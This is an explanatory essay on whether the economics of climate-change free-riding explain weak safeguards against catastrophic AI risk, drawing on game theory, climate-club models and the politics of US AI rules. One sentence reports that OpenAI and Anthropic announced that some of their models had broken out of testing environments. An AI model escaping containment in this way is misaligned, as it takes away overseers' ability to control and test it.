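# Climate Change Free-Riding as a Model for Catastrophic AI Risk, and Where the Comparison Breaks

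## Free-riding, climate change and catastrophic AI risk

Economists commonly explain weak climate policy as a result of free-riding. A country that cuts its greenhouse gas emissions pays the full cost, but every country shares the benefit. Each country therefore has a reason to do little and hope that others do more. Over the past decade, a number of philosophers, policy researchers and public figures have argued that companies and governments take too little care with powerful AI for much the same reason.

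If the comparison with climate change holds, the mostly discouraging record of three decades of climate diplomacy shows the obstacles an agreement on AI would face. Otherwise, people who borrow from climate policy may be solving a problem that AI does not have. The disagreement depends on a few ideas from economics and game theory.

### Externalities, public goods and free-riding

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than whoever takes it. A coal plant in Ohio adds to flooding in Bangladesh, and its owner pays nothing for the damage.

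In economics, a public good is something that nobody can stop others from enjoying and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) classifies goods by these two criteria. Ocean fish stocks are not a public good because a fish caught by one fleet is lost to the others, and satellite networks are not one because the operator can refuse service. A stable climate meets both criteria, and since it benefits every country, it is a global public good.

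Free-riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it. The philosopher Tim Juvshik uses a subway as an example in *AI exemplifies the ‘free rider’ problem*. Everyone in the city would benefit from having one, but each resident would rather let the others pay, and if they all act on that preference, the subway doesn't get built. A city can use turnstiles to keep out people who don't pay, but there is no similar way to exclude those who don't help protect the atmosphere from benefiting when others do.

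Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass death, lasting loss of human control or harm on a similar scale. For example, a terrorist group could make a pandemic virus with step-by-step help from a model. A frontier developer is a company or state project, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that builds AI models among the most capable of their time.

The public good in the comparison is safety from an AI catastrophe. This is easy to confuse with AI itself, as Juvshik does in writing that AI is a public good like the subway. AI services don't meet the definition because developers charge for their models and can cut customers off. Safety fits it much better because if one developer's precautions prevent a disaster, people who paid nothing towards them escape it too. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish safety from AI itself, and expect markets to supply too little safety because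 a company bears the cost of its own precautions and cannot capture most of the benefit.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Suppose two countries, A and B, can each cut their emissions or not. A cut costs the country that makes it 3 units and prevents 2 units of climate damage in each country. In each cell below, the first number is A's net gain and the second is B's.

| | B cuts | B does not cut |
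|---|---|---|
| **A cuts** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A does not cut** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B cuts, A gets 1 by cutting too and 2 by not cutting. If B does not cut, A loses 1 by cutting and gets 0 by not cutting. Either way, A is one unit better off not cutting, and the same is true for B. So neither cuts and both get 0, though both would prefer the 1 they would each get if both cut. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma. The problem arises because each cut gives the other country 2 units of benefit, an externality that the country making the cut does not count.

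The same dilemma can arise among any number of similar countries. If a cut costs the country making it *c* and benefits each of *n* countries by *b*, the dilemma arises whenever *b* < *c* < *nb*, that is, whenever the cut costs that country more than it gets back but less than the world gets back. This range of costs is fairly narrow with two countries but very wide with nearly two hundred, which is the intuition behind the economist William Nordhaus's model of climate agreements.

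A government can deal with free-riding within its own borders. When two factories pollute a river, the legislature can tax or ban the discharge, and the law binds both owners whether or not they agreed to it. Nobody holds that power over countries. Wulfsohn (2016) argues in *Friendly AI as a global public good* that this is why the world supplies carbon abatement, disease eradication and protection from existential risks only in part, or not at all. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and the table shows that a state does best by staying out while its neighbour joins. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015 both had to work within that limit.

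An agreement on AI would have to do the same. During the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must stay under human control (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). President Trump, whose country is home to several of the leading developers, rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

If a country that keeps polluting while the other cuts gets 0 instead of 2, perhaps because the other country taxes its exports, cutting becomes the better response to a cut (1 against 0). Not cutting is still the better response to not cutting (0 against −1). This is an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each player wants to cooperate if and only if it expects the other to do so, which makes both joint cutting and joint inaction stable.

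Each country's best choice then depends on what it expects the other to do. If A thinks B will cut with probability *p*, cutting is worth 2*p* − 1 to A on average and not cutting is worth 0, so A should cut if it thinks B is more likely than not to cut. In the original table, A does better by not cutting even when it is certain that B will cut.

Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI risk advocacy group, wants every country to bar AI companies from its market if they cannot meet basic safety requirements. This would penalize a careless developer in roughly the same way the export tax penalizes a polluting country.

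What an agreement needs depends on which game is the right model. Players in an assurance game mainly need a way to check on each other, but players in a prisoner's dilemma will break an agreement even if everyone can see them do it, unless breaking it leaves them worse off, now or in later rounds.

Writers on AI use both games and do not always say which they mean. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) describes an assurance game, in which restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that limits bind the other side too. Blomquist and colleagues say that rival states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each hesitates to spend on safety for fear that its rival will put the same resources into offensive capabilities or economic advantage. But that fear fits the assurance game at least as well, because a state in a true prisoner's dilemma would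 skimp on safety even without it.

### How the comparison reached AI

Wulfsohn's 2016 essay for AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, is more careful about climate than much of what came later. It takes its categories from the economist Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, which sorts global public goods by whose effort supplies them. Climate change mitigation is an "aggregate effort" good because it depends on the total emissions of all countries. Asteroid defence needs a "single best effort", and at least one capable country would probably pay for it out of self-interest. Nuclear non-proliferation depends on "mutual restraint", meaning that countries refrain from doing something.

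Wulfsohn classified AI differently from climate change. Taken alone, the technical work of making a superintelligent system safe seemed similar to asteroid defence. Stopping the governments that controlled such a system from keeping its benefits for themselves seemed similar to non-proliferation, and the fear that a rival might build one first could start a race that put speed ahead of safety. All of this assumed that governments would lead AI development, but companies led it in 2016 and still do in 2026.

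In March 2023, thousands of researchers and technology leaders published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. In an article that year, Juvshik pointed out that nothing could enforce such a pause. A company that stopped would give its rivals a lead, and the rivals would still share in the benefits of safer AI. Juvshik called climate change "a particularly close parallel" because the United States and India could free-ride on emission cuts by the European Union and China, just as China and Japan could free-ride on American regulation of AI.

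However, the AI harms Juvshik names are mostly things like misinformation and racial bias in facial recognition. An argument about those does not obviously apply to catastrophe, because a company that loses control of a dangerous system could be among the victims, while a company whose chatbot spreads falsehoods may lose very little.

In 2024 the language of public goods spread to scientific and diplomatic statements about AI. A Chinese report presented at the Shanghai World AI Conference in July treated AI safety as a global public good. In September, AI scientists from China and the West met in Venice and called for AI safety to be recognized as one, because loss of control or malicious use could be catastrophic for all of humanity (quoted in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*). Contributors to the UN's recommendations on AI, writing in the Taipei Times (2024), argued for an international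 scientific panel so that countries would start from a common understanding of the technology. They wrote that humanity had learned the need for this "the hard way from climate change". By September 2026 a UN-backed panel was warning that current safeguards were "unravelling", Aguirre reports.

The fullest treatment came in March 2025, when Blomquist and colleagues examined whether the public-good framework suits AI safety. The sixteen co-authors came from institutions including Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment and Tsinghua University. They broadly accept the free-rider argument but give several reasons for caution. Calling safety everybody's responsibility may take pressure off the few developers and states that could do most about it. Some safety research also makes AI more capable, so a state may refuse to share it with a rival. Emission cuts present no obvious equivalent problem, because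 a country that closes a coal plant does not give its rivals technology they could use against it.

Public figures took up the theme in 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic announced that some of their models had broken out of testing environments. In August Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, called the Paris Agreement "a useful model" in Pearls and Irritations' *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (2026). In September Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called slowing AI a "collective action problem" in an interview, *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi, 2026). The same month Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wrote that company self-regulation was "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). In October Terry Tamminen, a former head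 of California's environmental agency, drew on lessons from climate change in *World Needs U.N. Convention on AI* (2026).

Others who wanted global rules used different precedents. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, cite nuclear weapons and infectious diseases. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, argues that voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them. This is close to a free-riding argument, but Fauchet also illustrates it with nuclear weapons.

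### What the comparison claims

People who use climate change as a model for AI can mean different things. The weakest claim is that both problems cross borders. The Venice scientists base their case on this, and Juvshik calls the parallel close on the grounds that neither greenhouse gases nor the risks of AI stay in the country they come from. Hardly anyone disputes this, but a threat that crosses borders doesn't by itself give countries a reason to free-ride. An asteroid would also threaten many countries. If each cut in the table brought each country 4 units instead of 2, at the same cost of 3, both countries would cut without a treaty.

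A stronger claim is that the incentives are the same, so that frontier developers and their governments are in roughly the same position as A and B in the first table. Clark's phrase does not imply this, because prisoner's dilemmas and assurance games are both collective action problems, even though they call for different treatment.

Some also claim that the same remedies would help. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* cites existing agreements on carbon emissions as evidence that countries can reach binding ones on a contentious subject. Tech Policy Press' *After Paris* says that countries at the first of the annual UN climate conferences pushed for binding commitments years before there was a strong scientific consensus, and it urges the same haste with AI. But it also says that the later conferences "limped along" through road maps and non-binding declarations.

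Both sides of this argument cite the Paris Agreement. For Juvshik it is the standard example of free-riding, a voluntary accord that the UN cannot enforce. Palacio takes it as the model for an AI agreement, but the version published in Pearls and Irritations would be considerably stricter than Paris, because it adds political bodies that can impose consequences on those who ignore their commitments.

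The players' incentives don't always determine whether a remedy is useful. A scientific panel may be useful whatever those incentives are, and a carbon tariff is useless to anyone who cannot measure carbon.

The deeper dispute is over incentives, and there are four competing views. The first is that the climate explanation also applies to AI. Safety work benefits everyone but burdens only those who do it, so everyone does too little. The second is that even climate policy stalls mainly because industries, regions and workers fight over who will gain and lose from it, rather than because of free-riding. In the third view, AI development is a race in which a developer that cuts corners endangers itself along with everyone else, so each might gladly slow down if it could count on the others to do the same. The fourth starts from the possibility that a single reckless actor could cause a global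 catastrophe, in which case it would hardly matter how careful the others had been.

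## The view that AI risk is a free-riding problem like climate change

People who hold this view claim that even a well-informed government that faithfully serves its own citizens would do far too little about a danger it shares with the rest of the world. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) estimates the size of this shortfall for climate change by modeling how much each country would cut its emissions if it cared only about its own welfare. The model deliberately leaves out partisanship, ideology and short-sightedness.

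### What a country does on its own

A country's welfare in the model is its output, minus what it spends on cutting emissions, minus the climate damage it suffers:

*W* = *sQ* − *aμ*²*sQ* − *sγE*

Here *Q* is world output and *s* is the country's share of it. The country cuts a fraction *μ* of its emissions, and *a* sets how expensive cutting is. Because *μ* is squared, the first cuts are cheap and each further cut costs more. *E* is the world's total emissions, and *γ* is the damage one more ton does to the whole world. The country suffers only its share *s* of that damage, wherever the ton came from.

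Suppose that each unit of output brings *σ* tons of emissions when nobody cuts, so that the country would emit *σsQ* tons. Raising *μ* a little adds to its costs at the rate 2*aμsQ*. It removes tons at the rate *σsQ*, and each of them spares the country *sγ* of damage. The country stops cutting where the two are equal:

2*aμsQ* = *sγ* × *σsQ*, so *μ* = *s* × (*γσ*/2*a*)

A world government would count all of the damage, *γ* instead of *sγ*, and would have every country cut by *γσ*/2*a*. A country acting alone therefore makes only a fraction *s* of the efficient effort. The carbon price it is willing to set is also lower, at *sγ*. If a ton does $25 of damage worldwide, about $4 of that falls on the United States and $21 on other countries, by Nordhaus's figures (at 2011 prices). An American government that counts only American losses would then set a carbon tax of $4 instead of the efficient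 $25.

The world average weights each country's effort by its size. A country with share *s* makes a fraction *s* of the efficient effort, so it adds *s* × *s* to the average, and the total is the sum of the squared shares. Economists call this sum the Herfindahl index and mostly use it to measure how concentrated an industry is. For ten equal countries it is 10 × 0.1², or 0.1, so the world makes a tenth of the efficient effort.

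Real countries differ in size, and squaring gives the large ones disproportionate weight. A country with a quarter of world output adds more than 6 percentage points to the index, while one with a hundredth adds 0.01. With actual GDPs, Nordhaus gets about 12%. This simple version assumes that all countries have the same emissions and damage per dollar of output, but his more detailed model, with 12 regions and many periods, gives 11%.

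Nordhaus also describes free-riding over time. People alive now benefit from cheap energy, while later generations live with the resulting climate, so even a country that bore all the damage from its own emissions might put off paying to cut them.

Nordhaus judged that the model described international climate policy as of 2015 to a first approximation. This supports the model less than it may seem to, because several other explanations would also fit low effort around the world. The model does show that free-riding would be enough to produce low effort.

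### Why agreements stay small

Countries could agree to count each other's losses. If two of the ten equal countries form a coalition, each sets a carbon price equal to their combined share of the damage, and both are better off. It seems more countries could then join, one after another, until the treaty covered the world.

Each new member increases the cuts the treaty requires of the others. If one unit is the amount a country would cut by itself, and that cut costs it 1, then in Nordhaus's model every country, including the one making the cut, gets a benefit of 2. In a coalition of *m* countries, each member cuts *m* units at a cost of *m*². Together they cut *m*² units, which are worth 2*m*² to each member, so each gains *m*² after costs. If one country leaves, the other *m* − 1 members scale back to *m* − 1 units each. The country that left still gets 2(*m* − 1)² from those cuts, plus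 a net gain of 1 from its own small cut.

| Members | Gain from staying | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 16 | 19 |
| 10 | 100 | 163 |

Two countries will stay in a coalition together. Members of a group of three do equally well by staying or leaving, and any member of a group of four does better by leaving. Nordhaus breaks the tie in favour of the smaller group, so the ten countries form five pairs. Each pair prices carbon at a fifth of the global damage, so the world reaches a fifth of the efficient price instead of the tenth it would reach if each country acted alone.

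The loss in welfare is smaller than the loss in effort, because the most worthwhile cuts come first. In the same units, each country gains 19 if all ten act alone, 36 if they cooperate in pairs and 100 if they all cooperate.

In this model, the size of the stable group does not depend on how bad the damage is, so a more severe threat does not by itself make a large treaty easier to hold together. If each ton did ten times as much harm, countries would cut more, but the gains from staying and from leaving would grow in the same proportion, and the stable groups would still be pairs.

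Economists used the test in the table, whether any member would gain by leaving, to study business cartels before they applied it to environmental treaties. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) started from the fact that no third party can enforce a treaty between states, so the treaty has to be self-enforcing. Each member must prefer staying to leaving, and the terms must suit the members as a group. Barrett modeled such treaties in two ways, one of which has countries interacting repeatedly without end. In both models, when many countries share the resource, the treaties achieve little more than the countries would by acting alone.

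Because countries deal with each other for decades, the threat of losing future cooperation can deter cheating between two of them. The threat works less well among many countries, because the only punishment available within climate policy is for the others to cut emissions less. That harms them as well as the cheat, and Nordhaus compares it to a doomsday device. A small country that drops out can be fairly sure that the others won't abandon the whole agreement over it. Nordhaus therefore wants a penalty from outside climate policy, a tariff on whatever non-members export to members.

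Nordhaus concludes from the wider literature that coalitions without penalties are either small or shallow. A treaty can attract many signatories if it requires little more than they would have done anyway.

Economists disagree about whether payments between countries could hold a larger group together. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, argues that compensation alone has almost no effect, because somebody then has to enforce the payments. Nordhaus fears that it makes matters worse. If three countries share a surplus of 300 equally, two of them can propose to take 110 each and leave the other 80, and any new split invites another. Dutta and Mateen (2025), in *Climate Clubs, Participation and Efficiency*, are more hopeful. They too find that clubs without payments have at most three members. But if members can pay non-members, the club grows to half of all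 countries, and if payments can run in every direction, a club of all countries is one possible outcome.

### From carbon to AI

In the AI version of the free-riding model, the expected loss from a catastrophe replaces the damage from emissions, and the cost of testing, delay and lost sales replaces the cost of cutting emissions. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, applies the model this way in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). He calls the survival of the species a global public good, so each government has reason to hope that others will pay for AI safeguards and controls on the most powerful models.

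Leigh also includes people not yet born, who cannot vote, buy insurance or compensate anyone for protecting them. This is the most extreme form of Nordhaus's free-riding over time, since an extinction would leave no later generation to bear the damage or repair it. How much this adds depends on ethics, because someone who thinks an outcome can be bad only for people who exist will not count the lives that extinction prevents.

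An example shows the effect of counting only national losses. Suppose AI carries an expected global loss of $1 trillion a year, for example from a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of a catastrophe costing $1,000 trillion. Suppose a country could adopt safety rules that cut this expected loss by a tenth. The rules would be worth $100 billion a year to the world and cost that country $10 billion. Its regulator counts only losses at home, which it can estimate from the country's share of either world output or world population. The shares below are round figures for the mid-2020s, with output at market exchange rates.

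| | Share of output | Benefit counted | Share of population | Benefit counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 26% | $26 billion | 4% | $4 billion |
| **China** | 17% | $17 billion | 17% | $17 billion |
| **United Kingdom** | 3% | $3 billion | 1% | $1 billion |

If each country's share is measured by output, the United States and China would adopt the rules and the United Kingdom would not. If it is measured by population, only China would. In every case the world would gain a net $90 billion. If the cost of safety rises as steeply as the cost of cutting emissions does in Nordhaus's model, the United States would make 26% of the efficient effort by output and 4% by population.

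Using output assumes that losses are proportional to income, as Nordhaus assumes for climate damage. This suits a catastrophe that mainly destroys production and property. For deaths, weighting by output counts the average American about six times as much as the average person in the world. Using population assumes that everyone would lose the same amount, which suits a catastrophe that kills rich and poor alike, if a death has the same value everywhere. But governments of richer countries put a higher price on reducing the risk of a death. If the $1,000 trillion is a sum of each country's own valuations, output is probably the better guide, even for deaths.

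Both measures include all of the careless country's own losses, so the argument holds even if the disaster hits that country too, as long as most of the loss falls on others.

But even a small share of a catastrophic loss can be very large. Jones (2025) points out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head. For some 340 million Americans, the total is about $34 trillion, not counting foreigners or future generations. Jones notes that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

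A prisoner's dilemma arises only if a precaution costs a country more than the country gets back, but saving American lives might by itself justify the cost of many AI precautions to the United States. Blomquist and colleagues acknowledge that a great power may belong to a "privileged group", meaning those with enough resources, and enough to gain, to supply a public good whatever others do. Free-riding would still explain why such a country does less than the whole world would want, but not why a government that believed in a 1% risk, and had an affordable way to reduce it, did almost nothing.

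### The unmeasured steps

Nordhaus could estimate each country's share of the damage from a ton of carbon, but the writers who applied the argument to AI had no such estimate. The main steps in their case are assertions, though often plausible ones.

Juvshik describes two motives companies have for ignoring a pause. One is to benefit from the safety that other companies' caution provides, which is free-riding. The other is to get ahead of those companies. This is not free-riding, and the motive would exist even if no company's caution benefited anyone else. Juvshik does not estimate how much each motive contributes to the problem.

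He also assumes that the careless company would benefit from the others' precautions. This is true of carbon, because a ton that Europe does not emit is a ton less in the air over India. With AI, it depends on whether the careful companies' work makes the careless company's models less dangerous. Published safety research might do that, but a pause at one laboratory would not unless the others slowed down too.

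Juvshik's remedy follows from the theory more closely than his diagnosis does. Since voluntary compliance lets people free-ride, he wants enforceable rules, with fines, the power to shut down experiments and, in extreme cases, criminal charges. The American government could impose these on American companies, but its rules would not apply to companies in other countries. Juvshik therefore calls for global enforcement, but doesn't say who would carry it out.

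Blomquist and colleagues apply the free-rider argument to countries and research institutions as well as companies. They cite fossil fuels and the shortage of medical supplies during the pandemic as similar market failures. They write only that these actors "may" underinvest in AI safety, and they don't estimate the best level of spending or the shortfall. They add that treating safety as a public good could backfire, because a company that has to share its safety advances while paying for them itself has one more reason to let others do the research.

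Other accounts leave the same gap. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) asserts that countries benefit when others restrict dangerous AI but prefer to keep their own advantages. This is the free-rider's position, but the paper does not measure it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international panel of experts, is more careful and argues that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Its example is the use of AI to make intimate images of people without their consent, where the victims bear the harm. That is a clear externality, but a company's incentives could be quite different if the harm were a catastrophe nobody could overlook.

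*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with textbook cases of failed coordination. In a textbook public-goods problem, the incentive to free-ride follows from the set-up. The paper describes the incentive in the AI case as "argued, not derived", and adds that AI may be an assurance problem, in which each party would cooperate if it expected the others to.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) comes closest to a derivation, though for companies instead of countries. It models three AI companies that each choose how much computing power to spend on making their models more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research. A catastrophe at any one company would wipe out the value of all three, so each counts only a third of the loss that its speed could cause the group. This is Nordhaus's *s* with three equal players. The companies also compete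 for a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning it.

Because the model keeps these two forces apart, Gan can switch off either one:

| | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Free-riding and competition for the prize | 75% |
| Competition for the prize only | 33% |
| Free-riding only | 12% |
| Neither (one rule for all three companies) | 6% |

How much of the danger comes from free-riding depends on whether one removes free-riding or competition first. Ending free-riding lowers the risk by 42 percentage points if the companies still compete, but by only 6 if competition has already ended, because the two forces multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the danger gives every private gain from speed, including a better chance at the prize, three times as much weight relative to that danger. Averaged over the two orders, free-riding accounts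 for 35% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. In a milder scenario, where racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, it accounts for 56%.

Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose a strength of competition that would make the companies race at an assumed speed. The figures are therefore not evidence of how companies behave, but the calculation does show that free-riding could matter a great deal without being the main motive for going fast.

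Gan's common rule also leaves out most of what a public-goods economist would count, because it maximizes the three companies' joint profits without including losses to everyone else. The companies could therefore stop free-riding on one another and still agree on a pace that is too fast for the rest of the world.

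## The view that distributive conflict is the real obstacle

A government that accepted Jones's valuation of a 1% risk from AI but did almost nothing must have some reason other than free-riding. One possible reason is distributive conflict, a struggle within or between countries over who gains and loses from a policy. A rule that would benefit a country as a whole can fail because the people who would lose from it are better organized than the people it would protect.

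The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger think distributive conflict is what holds back climate policy. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), they reviewed the evidence for the free-riding account, using quantitative data, archives and interviews with political elites. They reasoned that if free-riding were the main obstacle, governments would make their action depend on what others did, and would do little until a treaty dealt with free-riders. They found weak evidence for either. Governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do, and with or without such a treaty.

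Some governments have acted on climate change without waiting for others. Finland, Norway and Sweden taxed carbon by 1991, before any climate treaty existed. The European Union opened its carbon market in 2005, four years after the United States abandoned the Kyoto Protocol. But in 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that did not also bind developing countries. That looks like conditional cooperation, though senators from coal states had reasons to vote that way regardless of what China did.

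Aklin and Mildenberger say that the pattern of climate policy can be explained without free-riding, and that the milder versions of free-riding theory make the same predictions as distributive conflict does. They do not claim to have disproved free-riding.

### Would free-riders react to one another?

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, object that standard models of collective action imply neither of the two predictions, so the tests don't show whether free-riding matters.

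Nordhaus's model supports the claim that countries will cut emissions unconditionally, but it predicts only small cuts. Its formula for a country acting alone doesn't include other countries' cuts, so the country makes the same effort whether the others do a lot or nothing, and it needs no treaty to do so.

In other versions, a country cuts less when others cut more. Suppose one country cuts emissions by *x* units and its neighbour cuts *y*. Each gets a benefit of 12*A* − *A*² from the total cut *A*, so each further unit is worth less than the last. The first country's own cuts cost it *x*². It keeps cutting until the marginal benefit, 12 − 2(*x* + *y*), equals the marginal cost, 2*x*, which gives *x* = 3 − *y*/2. It therefore cuts 3 units if the neighbour does nothing and only 2 if the neighbour cuts 2. Aklin and Mildenberger looked for positive reciprocity, which arises when countries interact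 repeatedly and reward cuts with cuts, and this is a way of overcoming free-riding.

So free-riding is compatible with a country doing less, the same or more in response to others. The theory therefore survives one test, but evidence about countries' reactions can't support it either, because any reaction would fit. Aklin and Mildenberger have a point about the burden of proof in their reply to critics, *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023). Economists mostly assumed free-riding in their models and did not look for evidence of it in the record.

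In *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, Melnick (2025) tests for free-riding, taking it to predict that countries do less when others do more, with data on climate laws in 199 countries and the EU from 1990 to 2024. Countries were more likely to pass laws after a year in which others had passed many, and two indices of policy strictness show the same pattern. But the measure of what other countries did the previous year is nearly the same for every country, so cheaper solar panels or a surge of public concern could also produce the correlation. Melnick presents these results as correlations, not as proof of cause.

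Melnick also used American elections as a test. If countries compensate for one another, they should have passed more climate laws after Donald Trump's victory in 2016 and fewer after Joe Biden's in 2020. Trump's victory had no detectable effect. After Biden's victory, the chance that a country passed a climate law in a given month rose by about 7 percentage points, compared with an average of about 12%. This is better evidence, though it comes from a single election in a pandemic year, and the comparison uses data from about four years on either side.

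In Melnick's explanation, free-riding still occurs but can be hidden by a larger effect. When one country invests in clean energy, its neighbour has less reason to cut emissions, but also learns that the investment may pay off. If that lesson is strong enough, the neighbour does more despite the incentive to free-ride.

*Calculating the Climate Reciprocity Ratio for the US* finds that other countries pledged between 6.1 and 6.8 tons of cuts for every ton the United States pledged. But the rest of the world also emits roughly six or seven times as much as the United States, so the ratio would be about the same if all countries pledged similar percentage cuts, whatever their reasons. The ratio alone is therefore not enough to conclude that other countries were reciprocating.

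How much a country does is probably better evidence than how it reacts. Sweden produces about 0.6% of world output. At Nordhaus's figure of $25 of global damage per ton, a Swedish government that counted only Swedish losses would set a carbon tax of about 15 cents a ton. The actual tax is above $100. No plausible estimate of the damage closes that gap, so something besides national climate losses must be driving Swedish policy. For years Sweden also charged manufacturers only a fraction of the household rate, as one would expect from a fight over who bears the cost, though fear of losing factories to other countries would have the same effect.

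### Conditional pledges and public opinion

More than 120 countries have made part of their pledges under the Paris Agreement conditional on foreign money or on what other countries do. This appears to be the conditionality that Aklin and Mildenberger could not find. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, tested whether such pledges win support abroad. In October 2021, the week before the Glasgow climate summit, they surveyed at least 1,000 people in each of ten large emitters: the United States, Mexico, Brazil, the United Kingdom, Germany, South Africa, India, China, Japan and Indonesia.

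In the first experiment, people read that countries needed to cut emissions by 30% on average by 2030, and chose a target for their own country. They later chose again after learning of a hypothetical foreign pledge that was equal to, higher than or lower than their first target. In some versions, the last ten percentage points of the foreign pledge depended on other countries doing the same. Only an unconditional pledge higher than their own target made people more ambitious, and only slightly. When the pledge matched their target, people were less ambitious if the last ten points were conditional than if the whole pledge was unconditional.

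In the second experiment, people chose which of two developing countries should get climate aid first. Offering to do more in return for aid usually lowered a country's chances, unless it had also promised large cuts with or without aid. In the third, people chose between pledges for their own country. They disliked conditions on modest pledges, but a condition raised support for the most ambitious ones by around 5 percentage points.

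Aklin and colleagues conclude that the public cares less about other countries' behaviour than people commonly assume, and that conditional pledges mostly please voters at home. The results of the first experiment are more mixed. Participants lowered their targets when the foreign country promised less than they had wanted, which could mean that they were cooperating conditionally or that they were influenced by the last number they saw.

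The result hardest to reconcile with free-riding is that people in all ten countries favoured ambitious unconditional cuts. A Briton who cared only about British losses would want about 3% of the efficient effort. But the survey described cuts only as something that "can be expensive" and gave no price. Voters who like a target may still punish a government that raises the price of petrol, and the distributive account begins with this reaction.

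### Owners with something to lose

*Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2020) describes climate politics as a contest between owners of assets that cause warming, such as oil fields, cattle farms and car plants, and owners of assets that warming threatens, such as beach houses and fisheries. Assets include labor, so a coal miner's skills count. Each side wants policies that protect its own assets, and those policies reduce the value of the other side's.

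Wealth also buys political influence, so policy today affects who will have power later. A carbon tax lowers the value of coal mines, which leaves their owners with less money to fight the next carbon tax. If the owners block the first tax, the mines keep their value and the owners can keep paying for lobbying. Nordhaus's model has no such feedback because each country in it is a single actor with fixed interests.

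Distributive conflict is harder to settle when owners could lose everything. Colgan and colleagues cite Belchatow, a Polish town of 60,000 where one coal company employs 8,000 people and most of the others depend on it indirectly. Residents would take little comfort from a general gain to Poland or the world.

They also distinguish free-riders, who are happy for others to cut emissions, from obstructionists, who don't want anyone to cut them. Their example of an obstructionist is Saudi Arabia, which they say worked hard to undermine the scientific report behind the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C, because cuts by any country reduce demand for its oil.

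Their account of the owners of threatened assets is weaker. A critique published by E-IR, an international relations website, questions whether these owners have ever had much influence. The Netherlands has acted only half-heartedly on climate change, even though much of the country lies below sea level. If threatened owners do not organize, the contest is between fossil fuel interests and environmental campaigners, and rising seas may shift the balance less than the theory suggests.

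### Strict AI rules in the United States

Suppose the United States required outside testing of frontier models, gave officials the power to stop a training run, and made developers wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one. Leaving aside the lower risk of catastrophe, the likely gains and losses would fall roughly as follows.

| | Might lose | Might gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Leading developers** | Time, sales, testing costs | Protection from rivals who can't afford to comply |
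| **Chip makers** | Orders for new training clusters | Little |
| **Investors** | Share prices that assume fast growth | Less risk of a ruinous accident |
| **Workers** | Data centre construction jobs | Time before AI can do their work |
| **Households near data centres** | Local tax revenue | Less pressure on power bills |

The political scientist James Q. Wilson, whose scheme Colgan and colleagues use, argued that policies with concentrated costs and dispersed benefits pass only if someone organizes the many who benefit. Wilson's example was clean air. AI safety also fits, because everyone gains from a lower risk of catastrophe but nobody gains so much more than others that they have a special reason to lobby for it.

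AI also lacks a good counterpart to the beach house. Some people own things that AI makes less valuable, such as an illustrator's skills, but those things lose value because AI works well. Someone worried about losing a job or paying more for electricity may join a coalition for strict rules, then leave it in return for retraining or cheaper power, neither of which would make a frontier model safer.

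The AI industry's survival may be less at stake than the coal industry's. A coal mine has no other use, but chips that can't be used to train more powerful models can still run existing ones. Even so, investors who paid for rapid growth would lose money.

These groups had many issues to fight over in American politics in 2025 and 2026. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A model in which the United States is a single player cannot represent a dispute between Washington and the states over who may regulate.

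In September 2025, California enacted a law requiring large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Many of the companies that pay for compliance are based in the state, while the whole world shares the benefit, so a strict free-rider would have waited for others to act. But the law is cheap to comply with, and the governor had vetoed a more demanding bill a year earlier. Nordhaus's model would also predict low effort without a treaty.

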